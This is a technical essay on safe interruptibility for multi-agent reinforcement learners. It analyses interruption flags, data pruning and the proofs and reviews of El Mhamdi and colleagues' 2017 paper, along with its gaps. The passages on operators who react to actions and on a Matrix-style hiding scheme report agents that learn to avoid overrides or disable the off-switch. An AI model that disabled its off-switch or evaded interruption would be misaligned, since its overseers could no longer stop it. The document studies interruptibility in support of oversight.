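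The remedy assumes that at the end of each step, before updating its Q-values, every agent receives a signal indicating whether any agent was interrupted in that step. This interruption flag, $\Theta_t$, is 1 if at least one agent followed its interruption policy and 0 otherwise; the lowercase $\theta_t$ is the interruption probability. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because agents already receive a reward and a new state from the environment at each step, and could receive the flag in the same way.

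The flag is binary and doesn't identify the interrupted agent or the forced action, so it carries much less information than a joint-action learner needs.

The flag is 1 only when an agent obeys an interruption. If b ignores a press of the button and follows its base policy, the flag stays at 0. If every press set the flag to 1, an operator who pressed every button at every step would leave the agents no steps to learn from.

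The flag must also be 1 when the forced action matches the one the agent would have chosen. Suppose an operator forces b to play 1 with probability θ = 0.9, b's base policy plays 0 with probability 0.95, and the flag is 1 only when the interruption changes b's action. Then 14.5% of steps are unflagged, and b plays 0 in 9.5% of all steps, so a would estimate that action 0 earns 9.5/14.5 ≈ 0.66 instead of the correct 0.95.

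Given the flag, the agents prune their data, which means that they learn only from the steps in which it is 0:

$$P_{\mathrm{INT}}(E)=(e_t)_{\{t\,:\,\Theta_t=0\}}.$$

Here $E$ is the full sequence of experiences and $e_t$ is the experience at step $t$. In EPFL's article, El Mhamdi describes pruning as adding "forgetting" mechanisms that delete parts of a machine's memory. In the formal version, the flag arrives before the update, so the agents never learn from a flagged step and have nothing to forget.

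### Lemma 1: why the remaining steps are unbiased

Discarding data can bias learning. If an operator marked every step that led to a particular state as interrupted, the agents would learn as if they could never reach that state. Lemma 1 rules out this bias for the interruptions the definition covers, where each agent obeys or ignores a press at random, independently of the action it would otherwise take.

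Let the agents be in state $s$, let agent $i$ play action $u$, and let $\tilde Q$ stand for everyone's tables. The lemma states that in the pruned data, the probability of a reward $r$ and next state $s'$ doesn't depend on θ:

$$P(s',r \mid s,a_i=u,\tilde Q,\theta)=P(s',r \mid s,a_i=u,\tilde Q).$$

To see why, write $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ for the probability that agent $j$'s base policy plays $a_j$, and $I_j(s)$ for agent $j$'s initiation function, which is 1 if the operator calls for an interruption. Agent $j$ follows its base policy with probability $1-\theta I_j(s)$. The chance that nobody is interrupted and that the agents play the joint action $a$ is therefore

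$$P(a,\Theta=0 \mid s,\tilde Q)=\Bigl[\prod_j \bigl(1-\theta I_j(s)\bigr)\Bigr]\;\prod_j \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The factor in square brackets contains θ but has the same value for every joint action. To find how often the others play each combination of actions in the pruned data, one divides this expression by its sum over all combinations in which agent $i$ plays $u$. The bracket cancels, and so does agent $i$'s own probability of playing $u$. What remains is the probability that the others' base policies give to their actions. Hence

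$$P(s',r \mid s,a_i=u,\Theta=0,\tilde Q)=\sum_{a:\,a_i=u} P(s',r \mid s,a)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The tables and the exploration rate determine the base policies, and the rules of the game determine $P(s',r \mid s,a)$, so θ does not appear on the right-hand side. The formula also holds when θ is always 0, in which case no agent is ever interrupted and nothing is pruned. The agents therefore see the same frequencies in the pruned data as they would without interruptions.

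In the matching game, suppose both agents prefer 0 and the operator interrupts only b, forcing it to play 1, with θ = 0.9. In 1,000 steps in which a plays 0, b plays 1 as forced in about 900, and a receives no reward in those steps. In the other 100, b follows its base policy and plays 0 about 95 times. Without pruning, a's estimate for action 0 is 95/1,000 = 0.095. With pruning it is 95/100 = 0.95, the same as if there had been no interruptions. If the operator forces a as well, pruning leaves only about one step in a hundred, but in those steps b still plays 0 with probability 0.95. Both agents keep preferring 0, and when the interruptions stop, they match 90.5% of the time instead of 9.5%.

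Pruning also removes the reason for tailgating on the narrow road. It leaves only the steps in which Adam didn't press the brake. With the earlier numbers, Bob's car earns 1 in those steps at a safe distance and 0.8 close behind. It therefore keeps its distance however often Adam brakes, as long as Adam's car reports each time he does.

### A reviewer's objection to the proof

In the published reviews of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected to the proof of Lemma 1. The reviewer wrote that a probability in the third equality lacked a necessary condition on the joint action, so the term could not be moved outside the sum.

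In the preprint, the third equality splits the probability that the agents play $a$ and nobody is interrupted:

$$P(a,\Theta=0 \mid s,u,\tilde Q)=P(\Theta=0 \mid s,u,\tilde Q)\;P(a \mid s,u,\Theta=0,\tilde Q).$$

This is the ordinary product rule for probabilities. The first factor doesn't need a condition on $a$, because the second factor already accounts for how the joint action depends on the interruption. The objection would be right if the split went the other way, with the probability of $a$ first and the probability of no interruption second, because that second factor does depend on $a$. In the example where the operator forces only b, nobody was interrupted if b played 0, but if b played 1, the chance that nobody was interrupted is only 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. The reviewer may have read a version with different wording.

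The disputed chain of equalities isn't where the difficulty lies. It only calculates the total probability of an uninterrupted step, and that follows at once from adding up the probabilities of all possible outcomes. The substance of the lemma is in the last equality of the proof,

$$P(s',r \mid s,u,\Theta=0,\tilde Q)=P(s',r \mid s,u,\theta=0,\tilde Q).$$

On the left, $\Theta=0$ means that no agent was interrupted in this step, while $\theta=0$ on the right means that no agent can ever be interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues give no separate argument that the two probabilities are equal, but the cancellation above provides one.

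They rely instead on Lemma 2, which they say rules out the bias. It states that once the state and the joint action are known, the reward and next state give no further information about whether anyone was interrupted. This is true because interruptions affect outcomes only through actions, but it isn't enough to rule out the bias. The lemma also holds for the faulty flag that is raised only when obeying changes an action, and that flag gave an estimate of 0.66 instead of 0.95. The other agents' actions in the steps left after pruning must also have the frequencies that their base policies would give them.

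An independent learner doesn't see the joint action, but its reward still carries some information about interruptions. If a plays 0 and receives a reward while the operator is trying to force b to play 1, b must have ignored the operator. Pruning removes most of a's unrewarded steps and none of its rewarded ones, and this imbalance corrects the estimate.

### Theorem 4

El Mhamdi and colleagues use Lemma 1 to prove that independent learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility if they prune interrupted steps, use a neutral learning rule, and have an exploration rate compatible with interruptions.

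The first condition, infinite exploration, also holds in the pruned data if θ follows the logarithmic schedule or one of the repaired root schedules, because the lower bound in the proof of Theorem 1 counts only steps that pruning keeps. The proof of the second condition splits the probability of an update by reward and next state, as it did for joint-action learners. The learning rule still doesn't use θ. The probability of the reward and next state depends on θ in the full data, since the learner's own action no longer fixes the joint action, but by Lemma 1 it doesn't in the pruned data.

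The second condition has to refer only to steps that the agents kept. Over all steps, the probability that agent a's table changes falls as θ rises, because a flagged step leaves the table unchanged. This seems to be the intended reading, since the proof starts from an experience in the pruned sequence. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how much pruning slows learning.

A smaller gap appears when the exploration rate depends on how often the agents have visited a state, as in the root schedule. Past interruptions influence the visit counts, which the tables don't record. These counts determine how randomly the other agents act, which affects an independent learner's rewards. Adding the visit counts to the quantities that the second condition holds fixed closes the gap, as does using the logarithmic schedule, which depends only on time.

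Pruning can also restore the weak convergence that the interruptions prevented. In a game with a single state, a discarded step has no effect on later steps, so the agents' base policies develop as if they had played an uninterrupted game with fewer steps. With the logarithmic schedule, the remaining steps still include every action infinitely often, and the agents still explore less and less. If their learning rates over these steps meet the usual conditions, Claus and Boutilier's theorem applies again, and the base policies approach an equilibrium. The agents' actual behaviour doesn't, since the operator may still be forcing them into a mismatch. This argument doesn't apply to games with several states, where a discarded interruption can still move the agents to another state.

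Unlike a joint-action learner, an independent learner using Safe Sarsa needs only its own next action, which it can draw from its own base policy. Pruning therefore makes the rule safe without announcements from the other agents.

### How much data pruning discards

If the operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, the agents keep only the steps in which none of them is interrupted, a share of $(1-\theta)^m$ for $m$ agents. At θ = 0.9, two agents keep 1% of their steps, and ten keep one step in $10^{10}$. At a thousand steps per second, ten agents would keep one step about every 116 days.

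The share of steps kept falls further as θ rises. On the logarithmic schedule with constants of 1, two agents keep 0.5% of steps at step one million, and five keep about 1 in 500,000. Few of the kept steps are informative. With five agents and two actions each, a given agent tries its less preferred action on a kept step about once in 14 million steps.

Pruning also delays recovery from past mistakes. In the earlier example, two mismatched independent learners needed about 900 uninterrupted steps before either changed its preference. If they began pruning while still mismatched and the operator continued to interrupt both with θ = 0.9, they would need about 90,000 steps.

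Pruning leaves much more data when the operator interrupts less often. The table gives the share of steps that remain if each agent is interrupted independently in a fixed fraction of steps.

| Agents | Each interrupted in 90% of steps | Each interrupted in 10% of steps | Each interrupted in 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{10}$ | 35% | 90% |
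| 100 | 1 in $10^{100}$ | 0.003% | 37% |

Pruning removes very few steps when there are few agents and the operator rarely intervenes, but even occasional interruptions add up in a large fleet, because every agent discards a step when any one of them is interrupted. In EPFL's article, Maurer says that safe interruptibility can work regardless of the number of robots. The guarantee does hold for any number of agents, but a large group might have almost no steps left to learn from.

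Another reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper called the pruning mechanism "overly strong" and asked how the analysis would change if agents could share a model of the interruption process. There are several ways to discard less, but the paper doesn't explore them.

An agent doesn't need to discard steps in which it was the only one interrupted. Lemma 1 takes the learner's own action as given, so it doesn't matter whether the learner chose that action or an operator forced it. The flag would have to indicate whether any other agent was interrupted. With two agents and θ = 0.9, each would then keep 10% of its steps instead of 1%, and a single agent would keep all of its steps, in line with Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning. With ten agents, the gain is still only a factor of ten.

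Second, the agents could share the random draw that determines whether they obey but explore independently. The bracket in the proof of Lemma 1 would then be $1-\theta$ whenever the operator interrupts anyone, and it would still cancel. Ten agents would keep 10% of their steps at θ = 0.9. But all ten would ignore the operator in the same steps, which is a serious drawback if the operator wants to stop the whole group.

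Third, the flag could be local, so that a car ignores interruptions of vehicles that affect neither its reward nor the part of the state it uses. If only two other cars in a fleet of 100 affect it, and each is interrupted in 10% of steps, it would keep 81% of the steps in which it wasn't interrupted itself, compared with 0.003% under a flag for the whole fleet.

The reviewer also asked whether learning θ could help, and in the matching game it could. If a knows an operator forces b to play 1 with probability θ, it can divide its average reward for action 0 by $1-\theta$ and recover 0.095/0.1 = 0.95 without using a flag or discarding anything. However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in θ when θ is high. If a believed θ was 0.88 instead of 0.9, it would get 0.79, and if it believed θ was 0.91, it would get 1.06, more than the largest possible reward. The rule would also violate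 the 2017 definition, because the size of each update would depend on θ, even though the average would not.

The flag can also serve as an input instead of a filter. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, for a simulated drone that a pilot or safety system may temporarily override. The drone's policy summarises its past observations in an internal memory. Overrides degrade that memory, so collisions become more likely after the drone regains control. The researchers tested three designs that feed information about the interruption into the memory. The best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard policy and performed no worse in uninterrupted flights. The study covers only one learner, so it doesn't address how interrupting one agent biases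 another. But its results suggest that agents may need to remember interrupted steps to act well, even if they shouldn't learn Q-values from them.

### Agents that do not communicate

Someone has to send the flag, whichever version the agents use. In the matching game, as shown above, an independent learner without the flag can satisfy the second condition only by ignoring its rewards. Seeing the other agents' actions would work in place of the flag, but the agent would then be a joint-action learner.

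The reviewer who objected to Lemma 1 also pointed out that cars on the same road may come from different manufacturers and may not exchange information unless some global norm requires it, and suggested discussing this in the conclusion. The published version of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper adds this discussion, which the preprint lacks, and warns there that safe interruptibility may be out of reach without any communication. The matching game gives a stronger result for independent learners that are supposed to learn from their rewards, since it shows that no rule can meet the definition in every game without extra information.

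The same conclusion also describes dynamic safe interruptibility as the right notion for reasoning about the safety of multi-agent systems that do not communicate. This is consistent with the warning about agents that receive no signal about one another only if "do not communicate" means that agents don't tell each other their actions or plans but may still use an interruption flag. Adam's and Bob's cars, for example, would not have to coordinate their driving, but Adam's car would have to signal that its passenger had taken over.

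A shared standard would also have to be reliable, and increasingly so as training goes on. Suppose learner a prunes its data but misses the signal for 1% of b's interruptions, with the operator forcing b to play 1 at every step. At θ = 0.9, a's estimate for action 0 is 0.87 instead of 0.95. At θ = 0.99 it is 0.48, and a prefers action 1. At θ = 0.999 it is 0.09. As b becomes more obedient, uninterrupted steps become rarer, but undetected interruptions do not. Since θ has to approach 1, a signal that fails at any fixed rate will eventually stop protecting the learners from an operator who interrupts at every step.

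## Interruptions that pruning does not correct

Pruning works because the remaining steps are a fair sample of what the other agents do when nobody interrupts them. This holds in the 2017 model because, in each step, an agent first observes whether its stop button is pushed, then obeys or ignores it at random, and only then acts. Whether a step is flagged therefore depends on the state and on chance, not on the actions the agents were about to take or on what followed.

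This assumption, on which Lemma 1 relies, can be relaxed a little. The operator may take into account anything that happened before the step, as Orseau and Armstrong noted for a single learner. The operator may even react to the learner's own action, because the learner keeps a separate estimate for each of its actions. But the estimates become biased if the chance of a flag depends on the other agents' actions in that step or on the step's outcome.

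The table shows new calculations of the effect in the matching game, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Both agents prefer 0, the operator interrupts only b and forces it to play 1, and agent a prunes. The correct estimate for a's action 0 is 0.95.

| Interruptions of b | a's estimate for action 0 | Does the proof of Theorem 4 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides before b chooses, all flagged | 0.95 | Yes |
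| The same, plus random false flags | 0.95 | Not as stated, but the same argument works |
| Operator overrides b's 0 after seeing it | 0.655 | No |
| One interruption in ten goes unflagged | 0.5 | No |
| b never sends a flag | 0.095 | No |

### Deleting whole episodes

Orseau and Armstrong's footnote on deleting interrupted histories refers to an example in which a single agent learns in episodes, which are separate runs from a starting state s0. In s0, the agent chooses between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2. Action a leads to state s1, from which the agent moves at random to s3 or s4. These values fit a task in which b leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later, while s1 leads with equal probability to s3, with a reward of 0, or s4, with a reward of 2/3.

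Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches s3, and the designers delete every episode in which this happens. All the remaining episodes that pass through s1 continue to s4, so the agent estimates the value of s1 as 2/3 and the value of action a as 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for a is 0.60, while the true values are 0.30 for a and 0.45 for b. The agent therefore prefers a and reaches s3 more often, so the operator has to interrupt it more often.

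The operator doesn't have to interrupt every time. If a fraction $q$ of the episodes that reach s3 is removed, the agent's estimate for s1 is $2/(3(2-q))$, which exceeds 1/2 once $q$ is above two thirds. Since θ has to approach 1, the agent will eventually prefer a.

The 2017 scheme avoids this bias because it discards single steps, and an interruption in s3 flags only the step that begins there. The earlier step from s1 to s3 stays in the data with its reward of 0, so the agent still values s1 at 1/3. Q-learning can use that step without the rest of the episode because it looks up the value of the next state in its table.

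But if the system attached the flag to the step in which the agent arrives at s3, pruning would remove exactly the steps from s1 to s3, and the estimate would go back to 2/3. This could happen whenever the time steps are long enough for an operator to react to a dangerous arrival within the same step.

### Operators who react to an agent's choice

Some safety systems check the action an agent proposes and replace it if it looks dangerous. Suppose that after b chooses in the matching game, the operator changes a 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and leaves a 1 unchanged. Agent b then plays 0 in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of steps and plays 1 by its own choice in 5%. Only these 14.5% of steps are unflagged, so a's estimate for action 0 is 0.095/0.145 = 0.655.

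Earlier, a faulty flag that went up only when obeying changed b's action gave the same figure. Here every flag is accurate, and the bias comes from the operator's rule.

With ε fixed at 0.1, the estimate falls below one half when θ passes about 0.95, and agent a switches to action 1. On the logarithmic schedule, ε shrinks along with 1 − θ. The estimate approaches 2/3 if $c = c'$, so agent a keeps its preference, but it ends up below one half if $c' < c/2$. Agent b's estimates stay correct because a's behaviour doesn't affect which of b's steps the operator vetoes.

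The designers could fix this by flagging every step in which the supervisor checks b, whether or not the supervisor changes anything. If the supervisor decides beforehand and at random to check nine steps in ten, the remaining steps are a fair sample again and a's estimate returns to 0.95. If the supervisor checked every step, pruning would leave no data.

When interruptions depend on what several agents are about to do, pruning the interrupted steps can hide the danger that the interruptions prevent. Suppose two cars reach a junction, and the other car enters at the same time as the first in 5% of cases. Entering earns the first car 0.3 if the junction is clear and −10 if the cars collide, and waiting earns 0. Entering is worth about −0.2 on average, so the first car should wait. Suppose an operator then prevents nine in ten of the collisions by stopping the other car, and the first car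 prunes those steps from its learning. Collisions make up about 0.5% of the remaining steps instead of 5%, so entering seems to be worth about 0.25, and the first car learns to enter.

The Q-values of joint-action learners don't have this problem. The proof of Theorem 2 takes the executed joint action as given, so it doesn't matter whether the agents chose it or an operator substituted it after seeing their choices. In the junction example, the entry for both cars entering would still be −10, however rarely both entered.

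Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved a similar result for a single learner in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add a function to the Markov decision process that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. This covers vetoes, damaged hardware and even a supervisor who inspects a neural network before allowing it to act. They show that the equations Q-learning solves have the same solution with or without such modifications. Q-learning therefore learns the policy that would be best without them, provided that it credits each reward to the executed action.

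Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward can learn to move towards states where the supervisor interferes less, or to choose actions that don't trigger an override. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), they try both to obscure their policy and to disable the off-switch. But Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores modifications to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because damage also modifies its actions.

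Their result would protect agent b's own learning from an operator who vetoes b's actions. It doesn't protect agent a's learning, because b's operator is part of a's environment.

### Operators who know more than the agents

Pruning also fails if the operator reacts to something the state doesn't record. In the earlier icy-road example, braking is worth 0.2 on average, but the car's estimate falls to about 0.02 if a passenger forces it to brake only on ice. Pruning the flagged steps raises the estimate to about 0.36, because ice then appears in only 9% of the car's data instead of half.

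So pruning replaces an estimate that is too low with one that is too high, and the car learns as if the road were nearly always dry. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume the agents see the full state. But El Mhamdi and colleagues say that interruptions are meant to let people react to situations the model leaves out, and a person who does that is using information the agents don't have. The assumption therefore seems hard to satisfy where interruptions are most useful.

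### Missed flags, false flags and agents that send none

Suppose the operator decides whether to interrupt before b chooses its action, but one interruption in ten goes unflagged. At θ = 0.9, agent b ignores the operator in 10% of steps and obeys an unflagged interruption in another 9%. Pruning keeps these 19% of steps. Agent b plays 0 in 9.5% of all steps, so a's estimate is 0.095/0.19 = 0.5, and a is indifferent between its actions.

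The acceptable rate of missed flags falls as θ rises. Agent a keeps its preference for 0 only if the miss rate is below 0.9(1 − θ)/θ, which is 10% at θ = 0.9, about 0.9% at θ = 0.99 and 0.09% at θ = 0.999. These figures assume that the operator interrupts at every step. If the operator interrupts only one step in ten, a 10% miss rate at θ = 0.9 has little effect, lowering the estimate from 0.95 to 0.94.

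False flags that occur at random only waste data, but those that depend on what the agents do cause bias. An agent that can't receive a signal from the others might try to infer interruptions from their behaviour. Suppose nobody ever interrupts b, but a's detector mistakes nine in ten of b's ordinary plays of 0 for forced actions. The unflagged steps are then the same as under the veto, and a's estimate is again 0.655. A detector that treats every sudden stop as an interruption would likewise delete most of the evidence that other cars sometimes stop without being interrupted.

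Some agents may send no flags, for instance because their manufacturer hasn't adopted the standard. On the narrow road, suppose many drivers share Adam's habit of braking in half of the steps in which Bob's car keeps a safe distance and never when it is close. In the pruned data, a safe distance earns 1 per step behind a car that sends flags and 0.7 behind one that doesn't, while tailgating earns 0.8. If half of the cars send flags, the average for a safe distance is exactly 0.8, so Bob's car learns no preference between the two. If fewer do, it learns to tailgate.

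The average is lower than the 0.85 one might expect because pruning removes steps only behind cars that cooperate, so two thirds of the remaining steps are behind cars that don't. This assumes that the state doesn't record which cars send flags. If it did, Bob's car could learn to keep its distance behind the cars that send flags, but it would still tailgate the others.

Another approach is to hide the interruption from the learner instead of reporting it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes this for one agent in a small simulated world. When an operator presses the button, the agent continues in a virtual copy of the world where the interruption has no effect, while a clone that cannot learn acts in the real world. Once the clone has returned to where the agent was, the agent takes over again. This agent scored 9,967, the theoretical maximum, compared with 9,945 for an agent that learned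 to disable the button. With several agents, the others would still see what the clone does, so each of them would also need a simulation of how the interrupted agent would have behaved.

### Effects that outlast the flagged step

An interruption can affect later steps that are not flagged as interrupted, so pruning keeps them. If Adam brakes, his car may need two more steps to regain its speed. Suppose he brakes in every fourth step while Bob's car keeps a safe distance. Pruning removes the braking step but keeps the next two, which have a reward of 0.4 each, and the last, which has a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.6, less than the 0.8 for tailgating, so Bob's car tailgates even though Adam's car reports every interruption.

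The proofs do cover this case if the state includes the speed of Adam's car. The slow steps then count towards the Q-values for low speeds and don't affect the value of keeping a safe distance at full speed. The proofs don't cover agents whose behaviour depends on a memory that the state leaves out. In the matching game at θ = 0.9, nine in ten uninterrupted steps come directly after an interrupted one. If b tended to repeat its last action, much of the data left after pruning would show b repeating what the operator had just forced it to do.

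Conrad and colleagues measured such an after-effect in their simulated drone, whose policy has a memory. They copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one flying the same mission without interruption, leaving its position and observations unchanged. This raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6%. Resetting the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because it also erased useful information.

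One long override did more damage than several short ones. The researchers simulated each mission twice, with and without overrides. In 48% of these pairs, the drone succeeded without overrides but failed with a single 20-step override. With four five-step overrides, the share was about 30%. Conrad and colleagues leave interrupted steps out of the update that makes good actions more likely, but still use them to train the policy's memory and its estimate of future reward.

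They also tested overrides in which a supervisor took over when another aircraft came too close. When the supervisor's intervention was partly random, the drone failed only in the interrupted flight in about 47% of pairs with the standard policy, compared with 24–38% with the three designs that received an interruption signal. When the supervisor always intervened, one of those designs did no better than the standard policy. These results are for one drone in a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

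### Operators who behave arbitrarily badly

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that safe interruptibility makes learning systems "resilient to Byzantine operators", and explain in a footnote that such agents can learn despite constant interruptions "in the worst possible manner". This is partly justified because their definition covers every initiation function and every interruption policy. A hostile operator can therefore decide when to interrupt and which actions to impose without changing what an agent learns from a given step. For example, the malicious Adam can't teach Bob's car to tailgate as long as Adam's car reports each interruption.

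But an operator who can see b's choice before overriding it, or who can suppress flags, falls outside their model and can bias the learners. At θ = 0.9, hiding one interruption in five would lower a's estimate to 0.34, and a would switch to the other action. Even an operator who stays within the model can leave the learners with almost no data, or steer them towards one of several equilibria, as happened with joint-action learners.

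The claim also concerns only what the agents learn. As θ approaches 1, agents obey a malicious operator almost every time, and the forced actions can themselves do harm. To limit who can interrupt, Orseau and Armstrong aim to make the agent interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, for example through a digitally signed message.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui used the same term more precisely in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017), which studies training spread over $n$ computers, of which up to $f$ may send arbitrary updates. The paper proves that no method that combines the updates linearly can tolerate even one such computer, and proposes a rule that satisfies a resilience property. The result specifies how many computers may fail and what the rule still guarantees. For interruptible agents, any number of operators may be malicious, but only in how they use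 the button. It would be more accurate to call the agents resilient to arbitrary interruption schemes with honest flags.

### An adversary who disturbs what the agent perceives

The same EPFL group added an adversary in 2018. Åslund's master's thesis, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which is closely related to a preprint with El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Maurer, considers a single agent with an operator and a third party who distorts the agent's observations. In one example, an attacker feeds a self-driving car false traffic reports to lure it onto a forest road for an ambush. A car that sometimes chooses a route other than the best one is less predictable and therefore harder to trap.

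In Åslund's model, the agent sees the true state until some time $t'$. After that, it mistakes at least one state for another, at least some of the time. He calls the environment "susceptible" before $t'$ and "infected" afterwards. His example has three states, x, y and z, and the operator can interrupt the agent only in y. From y, action a leads to z and action b leads to x. In z, action b earns 16 and returns the agent to y, while action a earns −30 and leaves it in z. In x, action a earns 15 and returns the agent to y, while action b earns −1. The best policy is to take action a in y and action b in z.

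Now the adversary makes z look like y. The agent plays a in z, receives −30 and stays in z, and nobody can interrupt it. If it no longer takes random actions, it never leaves z.

Åslund's thesis describes this trade-off. To escape, the agent has to keep taking some random actions forever, but then it never quite follows the best policy. The standard conditions for convergence, and the exploration rates in the 2017 paper, require ε to fall to 0, and the agent then loses its chance of escape.

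The thesis doesn't quantify the trade-off in the example, but it can be calculated if the wrong action in x or z leaves the agent where it is. With ε fixed at 0.01, the agent gives up about 1.2% of its reward before the attack and takes 200 steps on average to leave z. With ε fixed at 0.05, it gives up about 6% and takes 40 steps. Once ε exceeds 1/15, going to x becomes the better choice because the risk of accidentally playing a in z is too high.

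An agent that is still learning has a second way out. It believes it is in y, so it records the −30 under action a in y. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values of a and b in y differ by only 0.9, so a single bad step reverses their order if the learning rate is above 2.4%. The agent then plays b and escapes. But the learning rate has to fall for the Q-values to converge. At a rate of 1/n, reversing the order after 10,000 updates of that entry would take about 250 bad steps. The danger is therefore greatest for an agent that has finished training.

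Åslund also requires that the agent's random actions be spread over several alternatives, because an adversary could otherwise prepare for the second-best action as well as the best. They should never include unsafe actions such as driving off a cliff, which rules out ε-greedy exploration with a fixed ε. He therefore gives each action a probability based on its rank by Q-value and sets the probability of the lowest ranks to zero. This requires the designers to know how many unsafe actions each critical state has. A second scheme scales the probabilities with the Q-values and requires less knowledge, but it makes unsafe actions very unlikely rather than impossible.

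He calls an agent virtuously safe if it meets these requirements, keeps exploring, satisfies dynamic safe interruptibility, and converges. His Theorems 8.1 and 8.2 show that both schemes produce virtuously safe agents with Q-learning or Safe Sarsa. Permanent exploration also lets the interruption probability θ approach 1 faster. If every action keeps a positive probability, 1 − θ can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state.

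However, the convergence theorem behind these results assumes that the environment stays susceptible, which means the attack never begins. Once an attack begins, the agent might escape by chance, but the thesis gives no bound on how much it might lose or on what it learns from false observations. Åslund lists settings with several agents, operators and adversaries as an open problem, and asks how many copies of an operator it would take to withstand adversaries of a given strength.

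Later work on disturbed observations usually limits the adversary. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) restricts the adversary to a set of allowed changes for each state, because unlimited changes can make the problem trivial. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) considers an attacker who causes safety violations while keeping the reward high, so that the attack is hard to notice. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) considers an attacker who uses changes of limited size to try to drive the agent into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

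The interruption flag is an observation, so an adversary of this kind could attack it too. Limiting the size of a change doesn't help much, because the flag has only two values and the smallest change can make an interrupted step look normal. Limiting how often the adversary may change the flag would be more useful, though any fixed limit has the same problem as missed flags.

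## Neural networks, experience replay and on-policy learning

Even when every interruption flag is accurate, the 2017 proofs cover only agents that store a separate Q-value for each state and action in a table. Most current systems instead use a neural network, which computes all its Q-values from one set of adjustable numbers called parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe neural networks as a natural extension of their work. A reviewer of their paper, who considered such networks essential for most applications, asked what the biggest obstacle to this extension was.

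### States that share parameters

The last line of the proof for joint-action learners relies on each step changing only one entry in a table. In a network, each step changes parameters that many Q-values depend on, so learning in one state also alters the estimates for others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a related effect, in which failing to exclude invalid actions during training makes the policy worse even in states the agent has not visited.

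What a network learns therefore depends on how often the agent visits each state, and interruptions change that. The following example is new and does not come from the 2017 paper. A robot moves between a left room, where it receives a reward of 0 per step, and a right room, where it receives 1. In each step, it also chooses which room to be in next. The discount factor is 0, so the true Q-values are 0 in the left room and 1 in the right room, whatever the robot chooses. Its network has a single parameter $w$, which serves as the Q-value for both rooms and both choices. Since the robot rates its choices equally, it picks at random and spends half its time in each room. After each step, the update is

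$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha r.$$

Without interruptions, $w$ settles around the average reward, 0.5. If an operator tells the robot to go right at every step and it obeys with probability θ = 0.8, it spends 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of its time in the right room, and $w$ settles around 0.9. For any fixed θ, $w$ settles around $(1+\theta)/2$.

Yet no single update depends on θ. If $w$ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a step in the left room lowers $w$ to 0.45 and a step in the right room raises it to 0.55, whatever θ is. With $w$ in place of the table, the robot meets the second condition of the 2017 definition. If θ rises slowly enough, the robot also keeps trying both choices in both rooms, so it meets the first condition.

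The definition is easy to restate for networks, but it no longer prevents θ from affecting what the agent finally learns. A fixed point in the sense of the 2017 paper would require $w$ to be both 0 and 1, so none exists here. The robot instead settles where its updates cancel out across the states it visits, and that point depends on θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe preserving the one-step learning dynamics as an essential guarantee, but it is not sufficient for a network.

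The bias can change decisions. Suppose the designers could give the robot a different job, worth 0.6 per step. After uninterrupted training, they would choose that job, because $w$ is 0.5. After interrupted training, they would keep the robot in the two rooms, where it earns only 0.5 per step once the operator stops interrupting it.

Pruning doesn't help, because the flag marks the step where the operator forced the robot right, but the effect on $w$ comes one step later. If the operator interrupts at every step, pruning removes 80% of the steps in each room, and 90% of the remaining steps are still in the right room.

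A network with a separate parameter for each room would learn both values correctly, because it would be equivalent to a table. The size of the bias therefore depends on how well the network distinguishes states that interruptions make more common from other states. The problem can also arise with a single agent. Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem for a single learner whose actions are modified also assumes a table.

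### Replaying old steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They write that a network may overfit the states towards which interruptions push the agents, and suggest a remedy based on experience replay. With experience replay, an agent stores its steps in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, with or without its latest step. This lets it use each step several times and keeps the network from fitting only its recent experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose to replay steps more often if the agents have not been interrupted for a long time. They say this is likely to solve the problem, but report no test.

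The idea helps in the two-room example. The robot's position depends only on its previous choice, so steps that directly follow an uninterrupted step are split evenly between the rooms. If the robot learned only from these steps, $w$ would return to 0.5. If it replayed them ten times as often as the others, $w$ would fall from 0.9 to 0.64.

But the proposal can make the bias worse. Suppose the operator interrupts the robot only in the right room, and sends it left. With θ = 0.8, the robot spends 36% of its time in the right room, so $w$ settles around 0.36. If it learned only from uninterrupted steps that follow another uninterrupted step, $w$ would be 0.17, even further from 0.5, because long stretches without interruptions occur mostly where the operator has no reason to intervene.

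They may also be very rare. If an operator tries to interrupt two agents at every step and θ is 0.9, the chance that five steps in a row pass without any interruption is one in $10^{10}$.

### Replay with several learners

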